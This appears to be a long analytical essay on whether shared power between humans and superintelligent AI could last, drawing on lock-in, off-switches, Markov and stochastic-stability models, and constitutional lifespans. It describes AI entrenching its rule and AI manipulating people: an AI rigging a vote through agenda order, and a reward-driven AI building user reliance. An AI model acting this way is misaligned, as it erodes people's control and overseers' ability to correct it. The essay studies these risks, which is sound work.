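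A vote would also bind the people who lost it. Suppose 80% wanted the AI to write the laws and 20% did not. The AI could leave the minority alone in private matters, but everyone would live under the same laws. Yudkowsky recognises that a majority might use his system to harm a minority, but he still refuses to build in a bill of rights. He thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he expects humanity's extrapolated wishes to produce a better list.

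### Where does preventing catastrophe end?

An AI that intervened only to prevent catastrophes would need more control the easier catastrophes were to cause, even though it would have no opinion about most votes. Goertzel argues that as technology advances, people can do more damage with less money and skill. He asks what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they joined a terrorist group. If only large states could destroy a city, an AI could prevent it by watching a few governments, but if any competent biologist could start a pandemic, it would have to watch every laboratory and perhaps every home. Even the AI proposed in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, which is meant to be the simplest that could do the job, must monitor the whole world.

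Small risks would also force it to make political choices. Suppose a thousand laboratories each have a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. Together, their risk is about 1% a year. To reduce this to 0.1%, the AI would have to close about 900 of them, and somebody would have to decide whether to keep those working on cancer or on crops. Even if the AI let people choose which laboratories to close, it would still have decided how much risk to allow.

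People may not even agree on what a catastrophe is. If humans were gradually losing their influence to AI, a guard that ignored this would let them lose all of it, and one that tried to stop it might have to tell companies which jobs they could automate. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) describes an imagined future in which a decadent humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that has, or might soon have, superintelligence. Luck thinks a good AI should step in, even though the humans want to go ahead and the danger is to others. He compares such judgments to deciding when to interfere with parents. Outsiders should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly. He expects a superintelligence to see the borderline cases more clearly than people do, but people who disagreed would still have to accept its judgment.

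Yudkowsky's distinction between steering and preventing is the best available way to draw the boundary. An AI that steers toward a chosen future closes off the others, while one that prevents a few disasters leaves nearly every other future open. This distinction works as long as the disasters are few, but an AI that ruled out a thousand separate dangers could leave people very little to choose from, even if it never told them what to do.

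### Is a kind master still a master?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living under a superintelligent AI would not be free even if it never interfered in their decisions. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices, whether or not it ever does so. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them.

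Governments often interfere in people's lives, but citizens can challenge their decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow them. Sparrow doubts that humans could do this to a superintelligence. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans would fail it because they would have good reason to flatter an AI that might turn against them.

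The obvious reply is that an owner's mood can change, whereas a well-designed AI's might not. Permission that a master can withdraw at any time seems very different from a disposition that will never change, or from a constraint that the master cannot remove. Sparrow anticipates part of this. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people would not satisfy him, because it could still harm them if it did want to. He allows that people would be free if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because it was designed to be unable to want to. But it is hard to see much difference between an AI that is certain never to want something and one that is unable to want it.

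Sparrow's standard may also be too strict. Citizens of a democracy rely on the loyalty of their soldiers, who could seize power if they all wanted to, but few people would call the citizens slaves for that reason. Still, a coup needs many soldiers to cooperate, and each of them can refuse, whereas a single AI would not have to persuade anyone.

Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with such a limit, and wonders whether it would still count as a genuine agent. Luck answers the second doubt by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents. He accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humans but denies that this has to be bad. His example is parents, who dominate their children and probably should. He thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while something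 wiser can still stop them for the right reasons.

Luck concedes in his defence that the AI would be in charge. A better argument for human power starts from the political theorists Samuel Arnold and John Harris, whom he quotes on arbitrary power. On their account, power is arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures reliably give the people under it control over how it is used. By this test, even a permanently good character is not enough in an AI, because people do not control it. A constraint would have to protect people's decisions as well as their interests, or the AI could overrule them for their own good.

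Whether this counts as a mixed arrangement depends on what it means to say that the AI "cannot" override people.

| Why the AI does not override people | Are people free, in Sparrow's view? | Is it a mixed arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses not to, and could change its mind | No | No, the AI rules and lends people some decisions |
| It could, but it will never want to | No | Only if "cannot" includes "never will" |
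| Its design or some outside limit makes it impossible | Yes, if the limit covers everything that matters to people | Yes, for as long as the limit holds |

In the middle row, humans might make nearly all the decisions but have no leverage, so they would have no protection if the AI's values changed. "AI rule" describes this arrangement more accurately than "shared power", even if it lasted forever and people were content with it.

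An AI that cared about self-determination in Sparrow's sense would have a reason to go further and give people an off-switch that it could not later disable. Yudkowsky's plan includes something like this only for an initial period, when the programmers may halt the AI but not redirect it ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"). A permanent off-switch controlled by people would turn AI rule into a mixed arrangement. But people could then prevent the AI from averting a disaster, and the warlike humans in Luck's example would presumably switch it off before they attacked.

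## Which outcomes could never be undone?

An off-switch would let people take back power they had lent to an AI. Without one, they might still recover it, depending on what they had lost.

Human extinction would be permanent, unless whatever outlived us could recreate humans and wanted to. Other losses would be reversible, but not by the people who wanted to reverse them. An AI that ruled the world could quickly hand power back, but people who hated its rule might have no way to make it do so. Still other losses would take a long time to repair. If a country's engineers had forgotten how to run the power grid without AI, it could train new ones over a generation, provided nobody stopped it.

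Of these examples, only extinction is strictly an absorbing state. Unwelcome AI rule is like one for as long as the AI refuses to give up power. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) use a looser standard, calling a decision irreversible if undoing it has a large expected cost, which may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include using military force and releasing software that spreads itself. This is a sensible test for deciding which choices to keep away from AI, but people can sometimes undo decisions that meet it.

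A reversible loss may also become permanent because nobody wants to reverse it any more. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects that after AGI most new beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents or rulers may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed never to rebel. MacAskill therefore avoids defining "lock-in" as a state with no way out. He worries most about cases in which powerful people could change course but never do.

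### When is disempowerment permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis from October 2026, defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, with no realistic way of ever regaining it. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary handover of decisions meets this definition. People can have meaningful influence without supervising everything, as long as their institutions let them shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules AI operates under.

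The second condition is very hard to establish. If people had not regained their influence after a century, they might still regain it later. Two societies could also look the same today even though only one of them could still recover. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent therefore has to explain what would block every route to recovery.

The analysis also separates permanent losses that follow a catastrophe from those that do not. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a fifth of such catastrophes do permanent damage, which gives a 2% risk of permanent loss. If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe, the total risk is 5%, and looking only at catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

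The kind of control people lose also matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a city might be permanently unable to manage its traffic without AI but still decide whether to allow cars. The paper also mentions the objection that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. This is a fair point about humanity as a whole, which has never agreed on a direction for civilisation. Full human control may be a state people have yet to reach, rather than one they could return to.

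### Odds in a three-state model

A simple model shows how much depends on whether each outcome is permanent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each decade a mixed arrangement has a 2% chance of turning into full human control and a 5% chance of turning into AI rule, and otherwise continues.

If both human control and AI rule are permanent, shared power must eventually end in one or the other. The odds depend only on the ratio between the chances of moving to each, so the probability of ending in human control is 2/7, or 29%, and the probability of ending in AI rule is 71%.

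If AI rule is permanent but human control has a 1% chance per decade of slipping back into a mixed arrangement, AI rule is certain in the end. People might gain full control several times, but each time it would eventually slip, giving AI another opportunity to take over. People have a 29% chance of gaining control at least once before AI rule begins, an 8% chance of gaining it at least twice, and a 2% chance of gaining it at least three times. AI rule remains certain under different numbers, as long as the chances of slipping and of AI rule both stay above zero.

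| Assumption | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|
| Both ends are permanent | Human control 29%, AI rule 71% |
| AI rule is permanent, and human control slips at 1% a decade | AI rule, with certainty |
| Human control is permanent, and AI rule slips at 0.1% a decade | Human control, with certainty |
| Human control slips at 1% a decade and AI rule at 0.1% | No final state: in the long run AI rules 94% of the time, humans rule 4%, and they share power 2% |

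The final outcome depends on whether a chance is exactly zero or just very small, and nobody could measure that difference. The model is a poor guide to what will happen for that reason, but it shows why winning control once might not be enough. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. By that definition, people who gained control in the second row would have locked in nothing, because AI rule in the long run would have been equally certain before and after they gained it.

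The model also assumes that the chances never change. But a government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then another forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". To have any chance of lasting forever, the government must also reduce its risk of falling in each successive period. If that risk stayed at 10%, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to just over 10,000 years, and it would eventually fall. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each new period, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Human control could therefore be permanent even if it were risky at first, provided that people kept reducing the risk fast enough.

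### Why human control needs constant renewal

Reducing the risk that quickly would be difficult, because human control is in danger as long as anyone can build a superintelligence that people cannot control. Suppose a hundred groups could build one, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given decade. The combined risk is about 1% per decade. If cheaper chips and published research raised the number of groups to a thousand, the risk would be almost 10%. A ban would have to keep working through changes of government, and for generations that had never seen the danger.

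The strongest reason to expect AI rule to be more permanent than human control is that AI rule would survive a takeover by a rival superintelligence. An AI ruler would have to stop rivals too, but if one overthrew it, an AI would still be in charge. Humans would lose control if someone built a superintelligence that overthrew their government.

Shu and Wei propose three limits that would keep humans in charge without anyone having to prove that AI always behaves well. AI would have no authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, energy and computing clusters. It could expand its own permissions only slowly, within a limit that outsiders set and review. They present a theorem that control stays with human institutions under these limits.

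The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes that the limits always hold. If AI never makes an irreversible decision, of course humans make them all. The third limit is also weaker than the other two, since even slow expansion could become large over time unless the reviewers stopped it. Shu and Wei themselves explain that organisations would be tempted to loosen such limits because AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than people do. Loosening them could be dangerous even if AI seldom made a serious mistake, because small risks add up over many decisions.

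### How an AI could entrench its rule

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. MacAskill describes how this might work for a constitution. A dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then give it the means to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey it. The power would also store copies of the AGI in several places. Whenever an enforcing AI had learned enough that its goals might have changed, a stored copy could be reloaded to check it, which MacAskill compares to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution.

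Keeping several copies of an AI's goals can make their accidental loss extremely unlikely. Suppose an AI keeps five copies and regularly repairs any damaged ones to match the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage between checks, a majority will be damaged only about once in 100,000 checks. With nine copies, this falls to about once in 80 million. But these figures assume that the copies fail independently, and a flaw in the software that compares them could ruin all of them at once. Even with its goals perfectly preserved, an AI might also misjudge a world very different from the one it was trained for.

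Many of the things that ended past regimes might disappear as well. An AI ruler need not die the way human rulers did. New inventions upset old hierarchies, but MacAskill thinks a civilisation could eventually discover nearly everything there is to discover. AI surveillance would make it much harder for rebels to plot in secret.

The best objection to the claim that AI rule would be more permanent is that these arguments apply to any ruler. People could use the same tools to protect a constitution that reserved all major decisions for humans.

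But they would then have to decide whether later generations could amend it. Generations with that power might vote to hand control to AI, so human control would not be permanent. Without it, an AI could end up enforcing rules that everyone alive opposed, which would be hard to call full human control. An AI like Tegmark's gatekeeper, which blocks only the creation of another superintelligence, would be a reasonable compromise, but people would still depend on a system they could not remove.

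### What could end AI rule

*What is lock in* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, who co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*. Under Riedel's definition, values are locked in if a single AGI is the top decision-maker and its values do not change over time. AI rule might therefore be less permanent than it looks if the AI's values changed or it split into factions.

An AI that redesigned itself many times could easily lose some of its original goals, and its distant copies could easily come to disagree. Neither event would necessarily help people, because most changes in an AI's values would not make it want to give power back. If only one upheaval in a hundred returned power to humans, AI rule would last about a hundred times as long as a typical AI regime.

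A split would help people more if the factions needed allies. People might then be able to trade their support for a share of power, but only if they controlled something useful, such as a mine or a power station.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier book, Robin Hanson says he thinks the book confuses two ways in which values might stop changing. In the first, an immortal power takes over the world and suppresses all deviation. In the second, competition continues until the values best suited to it become the most common, without anyone imposing them. If the second process produced AI rule, that rule could last even if no individual AI did, so people could not regain power just by outliving one. They would have to outcompete whatever replaced it.

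An external shock might also end an AI's control. MacAskill expects advanced technology to predict and manage almost any environmental risk, though he also estimates a chance of about 50% that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if intelligent life on Earth disappeared for good. To return power to people, a shock would have to harm the AI much more than it harmed them. A solar storm that destroyed most electronics might do so, but only if people could still grow food and treat the sick without electronics.

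Finally, the AI might give power back by choice. MacAskill notes that even a global dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on what to value. He thinks such reflection is less likely under a dictator, who never has to hear an opposing argument, but an AI might reflect without opponents. Its designers could also set a fixed date for it to step down, as Goertzel does with his AI Nanny, although he would have it hand over to another AI. But if people had not run anything for centuries, the AI might reasonably doubt that they were ready to take power back.

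None of this makes permanent AI rule certain or impossible. The case for lock-in also rests on technology that nobody has built. In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, one advocate of the idea calls his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover, so he thinks much will remain undecided.

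### Could shared power become permanent?

One of MacAskill's mechanisms could make shared power permanent, rather than control by one side. If defending territory were much easier than attacking it, even a weak party could keep what it had. He thinks this might be true of star systems, in which case humans who received a few early on might keep them forever, however powerful their AI neighbours became.

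This would change the odds in the three-state model. Suppose a mixed arrangement also has a 1% chance per decade of becoming permanent, and that human control and AI rule are permanent too. The final odds are then 25% for human control, 62.5% for AI rule and 12.5% for permanently shared power. People who wanted to share power would have to maintain the balance only until they could make it permanent.

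Past periods in which defence had the advantage all ended when someone invented a better way to attack. MacAskill suggests that the advantage could last this time if defence still had it once nothing important was left to invent. Humans would also need AIs to defend a star system for them, so they would have to trust those AIs even if they had nothing to fear from their neighbours.

A treaty might work on Earth. MacAskill describes two countries that build all their military and police AI to obey the same agreement, so that neither country can break it. If humans and a superintelligence could do this, it would solve the commitment problem. But each side would have to verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty. Humans would have to inspect minds far more capable than their own, and finish before the AI became strong enough to refuse.

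## How long could an unstable arrangement last?

Humans could finish such an inspection only if the existing balance lasted long enough, and knowing whether it is stable isn't enough to predict how long it will last. An unstable arrangement can last for decades, and one that recovers from every small shock can still collapse next year after a large one.

### Slow departure

Near a knife-edge, a small imbalance grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ (lambda) is the growth rate. An imbalance of 1% takes about 39 years to reach 50% if λ is 0.1 per year, and about four years if λ is 1 per year. The formula is accurate only for small imbalances, so the later part of each estimate is rough.

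Starting closer to the balance point adds less time than one might expect. With λ at 0.1, a hundredfold cut in the initial imbalance, from 1% to 0.01%, adds 46 years. Halving λ doubles the delay for any initial imbalance, which adds 39 years when the imbalance is 1%. People who wanted more time would therefore do better to weaken the feedback than to improve the starting position.

They could not hold a perfect position anyway, because small disturbances never stop. *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (Koch, Nandan and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that pass close to a series of saddles, like the ones in the models of delegation. The time such a system spends near the saddles is roughly proportional to |ln σ|/λ, where σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise, so more noise shortens the stay.

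An arrangement can also linger after its equilibrium has disappeared. Suppose rising AI capability made a stable middle merge with the edge of its basin, so that both vanished. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, in *Transient phenomena in ecology*, call the remnant of such an equilibrium a ghost. They picture a ball in a well that gradually gets shallower. Once the well is gone, the ball starts to roll, but on nearly flat ground it may stay close to its old position for a long time. In one of their models, an invading species eventually drives out a native one, but the two appear to coexist for so long that an observer could easily think the arrangement was permanent.

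Koch and colleagues describe a ghost with the equation dx/dt = α + x², where α measures how far conditions have moved past the point at which the equilibrium vanished. The system takes about π/√α units of time to pass through the ghost, which is 31 units if α is 0.01 and 314 if α is 0.0001. *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) reports numerical results that fit the same kind of law in a more complicated model.

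In the simulations by Koch and colleagues, only quite strong noise had much effect on the delay. That may not hold everywhere, since *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) cites work in which noise shortens the delay.

Some Dutch lakes seem to have behaved like this. After the water level dropped in about 70 shallow lakes, plants grew and the water cleared. When the level rose again, some lakes turned murky at once, but others stayed clear for more than four years. Hastings and colleagues think the clear state was no longer stable during that time.

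Shared power could linger in the same way, but only if conditions stayed close to the tipping point. If AI capability kept rising, α would rise too, and the delay would be much shorter than we would estimate from today's α.

When such a delay ends, the cause may be hard to find. *Long-living transients in ecological models* (Morozov, Feudel and colleagues, 2025) uses "metastability" for a system that works normally for a long time and then changes abruptly, either long after a change in conditions or without one. For example, if humans lost their share of power in 2080, the decisive change might have happened in 2050.

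A slow change that nobody tracks can have a similar effect. Spruce budworms, insects that eat fir needles, can stay rare for decades while the foliage slowly grows back, and then multiply suddenly. Human skill might also change slowly, though it would decline rather than grow. An economy could look steady for thirty years while the last people able to run it without AI retired.

### Rare escape

Some arrangements end only through bad luck. If the risk of collapse is the same every year, the expected lifetime is 1 divided by that risk, so a 1% risk gives 100 years. Half of such arrangements would collapse within 69 years, which is shorter than the average because a few very long-lived ones raise it.

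An unstable arrangement can last a very long time if it collapses only when several things go wrong at once. Game theorists have studied this in models of social conventions. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) describes people who do best by doing what others do, know only part of what others have done, and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, these people typically follow one particular convention almost all of the time in the long run. Young calls that convention stochastically stable.

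Suppose ten large institutions each decide every year whether to let humans make their major decisions. Doing so is profitable only if at least seven of them did it the year before, because otherwise faster competitors take their business. Each institution also has a 10% chance per year of making the unprofitable choice. If all ten start with humans in charge, human control stays profitable until at least four institutions abandon it in the same year. The chance of that is about 1.3% each year, so the expected wait is 78 years. Human control would become profitable again only if at least seven institutions chose it in the same year, and the expected wait for that is about 110,000 years. In the long run, humans would be in charge less than 0.1% of the time.

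But if the chance of a lapse is 1% instead of 10%, the expected wait before humans lose control rises from 78 years to about 500,000. AI control is still the stochastically stable convention, because the expected wait to leave it is even longer, but few people would worry about losing control that far in the future.

The wait generally grows exponentially with the height of the barrier that random events must push the system over, which here is the number of institutions that must lapse at once. If there were twenty institutions, again each with a 10% chance of lapsing, and at least eight had to lapse together, the wait would be about 2,400 years instead of 78.

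*Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) recounts that critics saw waits like these as a problem for the theory, because societies would take unacceptably long to reach their supposed long-run equilibrium. But a long wait is good for people who like the convention they already have.

But these huge numbers depend on the lapses being independent. If all ten institutions ran on the same AI model, and there was a 1% chance each year that a faulty update made them all lapse together, the wait would shrink from 500,000 years to about 100. Norman also reports a more general objection by the economists Bergin and Lipman. If the chance of a mistake varies with the situation, some pattern of mistakes can make almost any convention prevail in the long run, as long as each party would lose by abandoning it alone.

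Large changes also happen faster when they can proceed through a series of smaller ones, as *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) showed. If a change needs four failures in the same year, each with a one-in-ten chance, it has a one-in-10,000 chance per year. If two failures are enough to reach a halfway point that holds by itself, and two more complete the change, each step has a one-in-100 chance per year, and the whole change may take only a few hundred years.

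Gradual disempowerment would offer many such stopping places, because a society could hand over its courts and then settle before handing over its budget. The number of partners each person deals with also matters. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) shows that history largely determines which convention a large population follows if everyone deals with everyone, but not necessarily if people deal only with a few neighbours. In the second case, a lapse among a few neighbours could spread without the whole society failing at once.

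In the three-state model, AI rule is certain in the end because human control sometimes slips, but the expected time to reach it from a mixed arrangement is also long, at 600 years. On average, people spend 200 of those years sharing power and 400 in full control. This average is misleading for planning because the possible histories differ widely. In 71% of them, people never gain full control, and AI rule begins after an average of about 143 years. Across all histories, there is an even chance that AI rule begins within about 170 years.

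### Risk that falls with age

Shared power could last forever if its risk of collapse kept falling fast enough. MacAskill suggests that a government's risk might fall this way. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 5% and decays with a time constant of 20 years, falling to 37% of its previous level every 20 years. Adding up the risk over all future time gives 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the chance of lasting forever is e^(−1), or 37%.

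Most of the danger comes early. About 47% of such arrangements collapse in the first 20 years. One that survives 20 years has a 69% chance of lasting forever, and one that survives 50 years has a 92% chance. These figures assume that the yearly risk of collapse falls to zero. If it levelled off at 0.1% instead, none would last forever, but those that got through the early danger would last about another thousand years on average.

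National constitutions provide some evidence about such risks in practice. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 new constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the typical lifespan at nineteen years.

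Constitutions do seem to become less likely to die as they age, but only slightly. According to a passage from the book in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the yearly risk of death peaks at about 27 per 1,000 when a constitution is fifteen years old and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by the age of fifty. These figures don't fit the nineteen-year lifespan well, since a risk that never exceeded 27 per 1,000 would leave at least 59% of constitutions in force after nineteen years. The way the risk changes with age is probably more informative than the rates themselves. If the risk stayed at 20 per 1,000, a fifty-year-old constitution could expect to last another fifty years.

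Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious leader who finds its limits inconvenient, often during a crisis. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from running again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. No outside power enforces a constitution, so its survival depends on citizens and officials agreeing on what counts as a violation and expecting each other to resist one. A written text helps them coordinate, and wide participation in drafting and approving it gives them more reason to defend it.

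Nobody outside a pact between humans and a superintelligence could enforce it either, so humans would have to enforce it themselves. They could do that only if they could still stop the AI by acting together. Vargas needed soldiers and officials to go along with him, but a superintelligence might not need human cooperation.

Constitutions also last longer when they are easy to amend. In The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton credit flexibility for the survival of Norway's 200-year-old constitution. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, although many of the others were too young to have done so. Elkins and colleagues expect rigid constitutions to do especially badly when technology changes fast. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to subjects such as railways and telegraphs.

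However, a flexible text can outlive the balance of power it was meant to protect. Elkins and colleagues point out that a leader who wants more power may amend the constitution to allow it. If humans revised their pact every time the AI wanted better terms, the pact might last for centuries while their share of power fell to nothing. A distribution of power can also outlive the text. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards, and its government remained authoritarian throughout. A constitution's lifespan is therefore only a rough guide to how long a division of power lasts.

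### Constant correction

A bicycle at rest falls over, but a rider keeps a moving one upright by steering into each fall as it begins. People could similarly maintain an unstable balance of power by taxing, regulating or breaking up whatever had gained too much. This works only if they correct each imbalance faster than it grows.

Suppose people measure the imbalance at regular intervals and undo three quarters of it each time. Between corrections it grows by a factor of e^(λT), where T is the interval. The imbalance shrinks over time only if this factor is less than four, so T must be less than 1.39/λ.

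| Growth rate of an imbalance, λ | Time from 1% to 50% without correction | Longest interval between corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per year | 39 years | 14 years |
| 1 per year | 4 years | 17 months |
| 10 per year | 20 weeks | 7 weeks |

A parliament that acted every four years would easily keep the imbalance in check in the first case. In the second, the imbalance would grow 55-fold between corrections, and undoing three quarters of it would still leave it almost 14 times as large as it was four years earlier. Weaker corrections would have to come more often. If people could undo only a tenth of the imbalance each time, they would have to act about once a year even in the slowest case.

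Trivedi and colleagues point out that human institutions can take years to adjust. If AI shifted the balance of power within weeks, their corrections would therefore come too late.

A cap on AI progress would slow the collapse of an unstable arrangement if it reduced λ. People could also agree in advance on automatic responses, like the trading halts that stock exchanges impose after a sharp drop in prices. An automatic halt acts at machine speed and gives people time to think. But it works only for dangers that someone foresaw and can measure, and only if the AI cannot get around it.

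The other answer is to let AI do the steering. Trivedi and colleagues discuss "digital institutions" that would judge the behaviour of AI agents as fast as the agents act. The human share of power would then depend on whoever kept these institutions honest. People might still manage that at their own pace. If the steering AI's bias against humans grew at a rate of only 0.1 a year, a thorough human review once a decade would be enough, even if the AI had to make corrections every hour.

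But the reviewers would need to stay skilled enough to tell that something was wrong. If they have not had to intervene for twenty years, they may not be much of a safeguard.

### Which clock?

All these durations are in calendar years, which may be the wrong unit. Ecologists often count in generations, because algae that divide every day can change much more in a summer than animals that breed once a year. Hastings and colleagues give durations in both years and generations for systems that stayed in a temporary state for a long time.

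| System | Duration in generations | Duration on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Plankton in laboratory tanks and lakes | 40–100 | 3–8 weeks |
| Flour beetles in a laboratory | 15 | About 70 weeks |
| Dungeness crabs | 10–15 | 45 years |

The crabs' temporary state lasted hundreds of times as long as the plankton's in calendar time, but it was the shortest of the three when measured in generations.

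If each new generation of AI systems could upset the balance, the number of generations matters more than the number of years. Suppose an arrangement faces a 0.5% yearly risk from events whose frequency doesn't depend on the speed of technological change, such as elections or natural disasters, and another 0.5% from technological change at its present speed. Its expected lifetime would be 100 years. If technological change became ten times faster, the total risk would rise to 5.5% a year and the expected lifetime would fall to about 18 years.

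Continued acceleration in technological change would be worse. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of collapse reaches 50% after 69 years. If the risk started at 1% a year but doubled every five years, it would reach 50% after 17 years. Unlike a constitution that becomes safer with age, such an arrangement would become more dangerous, and its having lasted a century would not be reassuring if most of the technological change had happened in the last decade.

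Calendar time still matters because AI does not speed up childhood or the growth of trust between generations. Power stations and mines also take years to build, and will until machines can build them much faster. An arrangement that lasted thirty years might see as much invention as the previous three centuries, but children born at its start would be only thirty when it ended.

### What a long reprieve would be worth

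If shared power lasted 200 years, about 26 billion people would be born during it, assuming roughly today's rate of 130 million births a year. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now and their grandchildren might think this almost as good as a permanent arrangement, if it treated humans well. But what came afterwards would matter far more to someone who cares equally about people living a million years from now.

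Delaying the end of shared power doesn't by itself improve what follows. In the three-state model with human control and AI rule both permanent, halving the rate of transition to each doubles the expected length of shared power from about 143 years to 286, but humans still end up in control only 29% of the time.

The time becomes more valuable if people use it to change those chances. Suppose that after a century they learned enough about alignment or verification to halve the risk of AI rule, from 5% to 2.5% per decade. Their overall chance of ending up in control would rise from 29% to 36%. If they learned the same thing after only thirty years, it would rise to 41%, because the arrangement would be less likely to have collapsed before then.

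## Is power between humans and AI a single quantity?

Work that halves the risk of AI rule is easier to value if people agree on what counts as AI rule. The three-state model sorts every world into human control, AI rule or a mixture, and the one-variable example reduces the balance to a single share, h. Both treat power as a single quantity, so that whatever humans lose AI gains, but real arrangements might not fit that description.

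### Power over people and power to act

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the ability to do a wide range of things oneself.

If one party gains illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other party always loses. Legitimate power over others need not weaken them. A coach has power over a team, for example, but players who agreed to the training are not weaker for it. Both parties can also gain power-to, the ability to achieve their goals. A researcher who cures cancer might become rich, and the patients gain years of life.

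AI could increase everyone's power to act and still leave humans with less say over the outcome. Suppose AI makes every person ten times as able to get what they want, but AI systems gain so much power that total power grows a thousandfold. The human share then falls from 100% to 1%.

Bales thinks a simple argument for human disempowerment confuses power-to with power-over. The argument starts from the claim that AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, which is about power-to. It concludes that humans must lose, which would follow only if AI sought power-over. The conclusion may still be true, but the argument needs another step, such as that AI might take resources people need, or might control people because it wants their labour or fears their interference. Bales points out that the motive for control may exist only in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A weaker AI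 could not control humans, and a much stronger one might gain too little from controlling them to try.

Bales describes two kinds of disempowerment other than domination. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity could lose this influence while people keep the ability to live well. In one of his cases, humans keep most of Earth and flourish there, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy and give humans no say in it. Humans might then own 90% of Earth but less than a billionth of everything, so the human share depends on whether one counts only Earth or everything. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether such people would be disempowered at all.

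Humans can also lose control without AI gaining any, as Chin and colleagues argue, so power can't always be described as two shares that add up to 1. If trading software with no plans of its own kept disrupting the food supply, people could no longer feed themselves reliably, but nothing else would control the food supply either.

### Authority and influence

People can hold every formal power and still have little effect on what happens. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that whoever controls which options people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

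An AI without a vote can determine the result of a decision by controlling the order of votes. Suppose three ministers must choose between plans A, B and C. They always vote for the plan they prefer, and an AI sets the agenda. The first minister ranks the plans A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In a vote between two plans, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. If the AI wants plan A, it first puts B against C, and then puts the winner, B, against A. A different order would produce B or C.

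Influence can also grow while authority stays the same. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who takes advice from an AI and is always free to ignore it. The person follows the advice with probability ε (epsilon), which changes from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η (eta) is how strongly the AI's messages build it. If δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a person who starts fully independent follows the advice more than half the time after nine rounds, and reliance eventually levels off at two thirds. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

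An AI's incentive to build reliance can depend on how long the relationship lasts. In another of Oberman's examples, an AI that earns approval for each answer does best by building no reliance when sessions last fifteen rounds, but does better by building some when they last sixteen. Tests based on short sessions could therefore miss this incentive. Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, so it probably exaggerates how much influence people lose to a good adviser.

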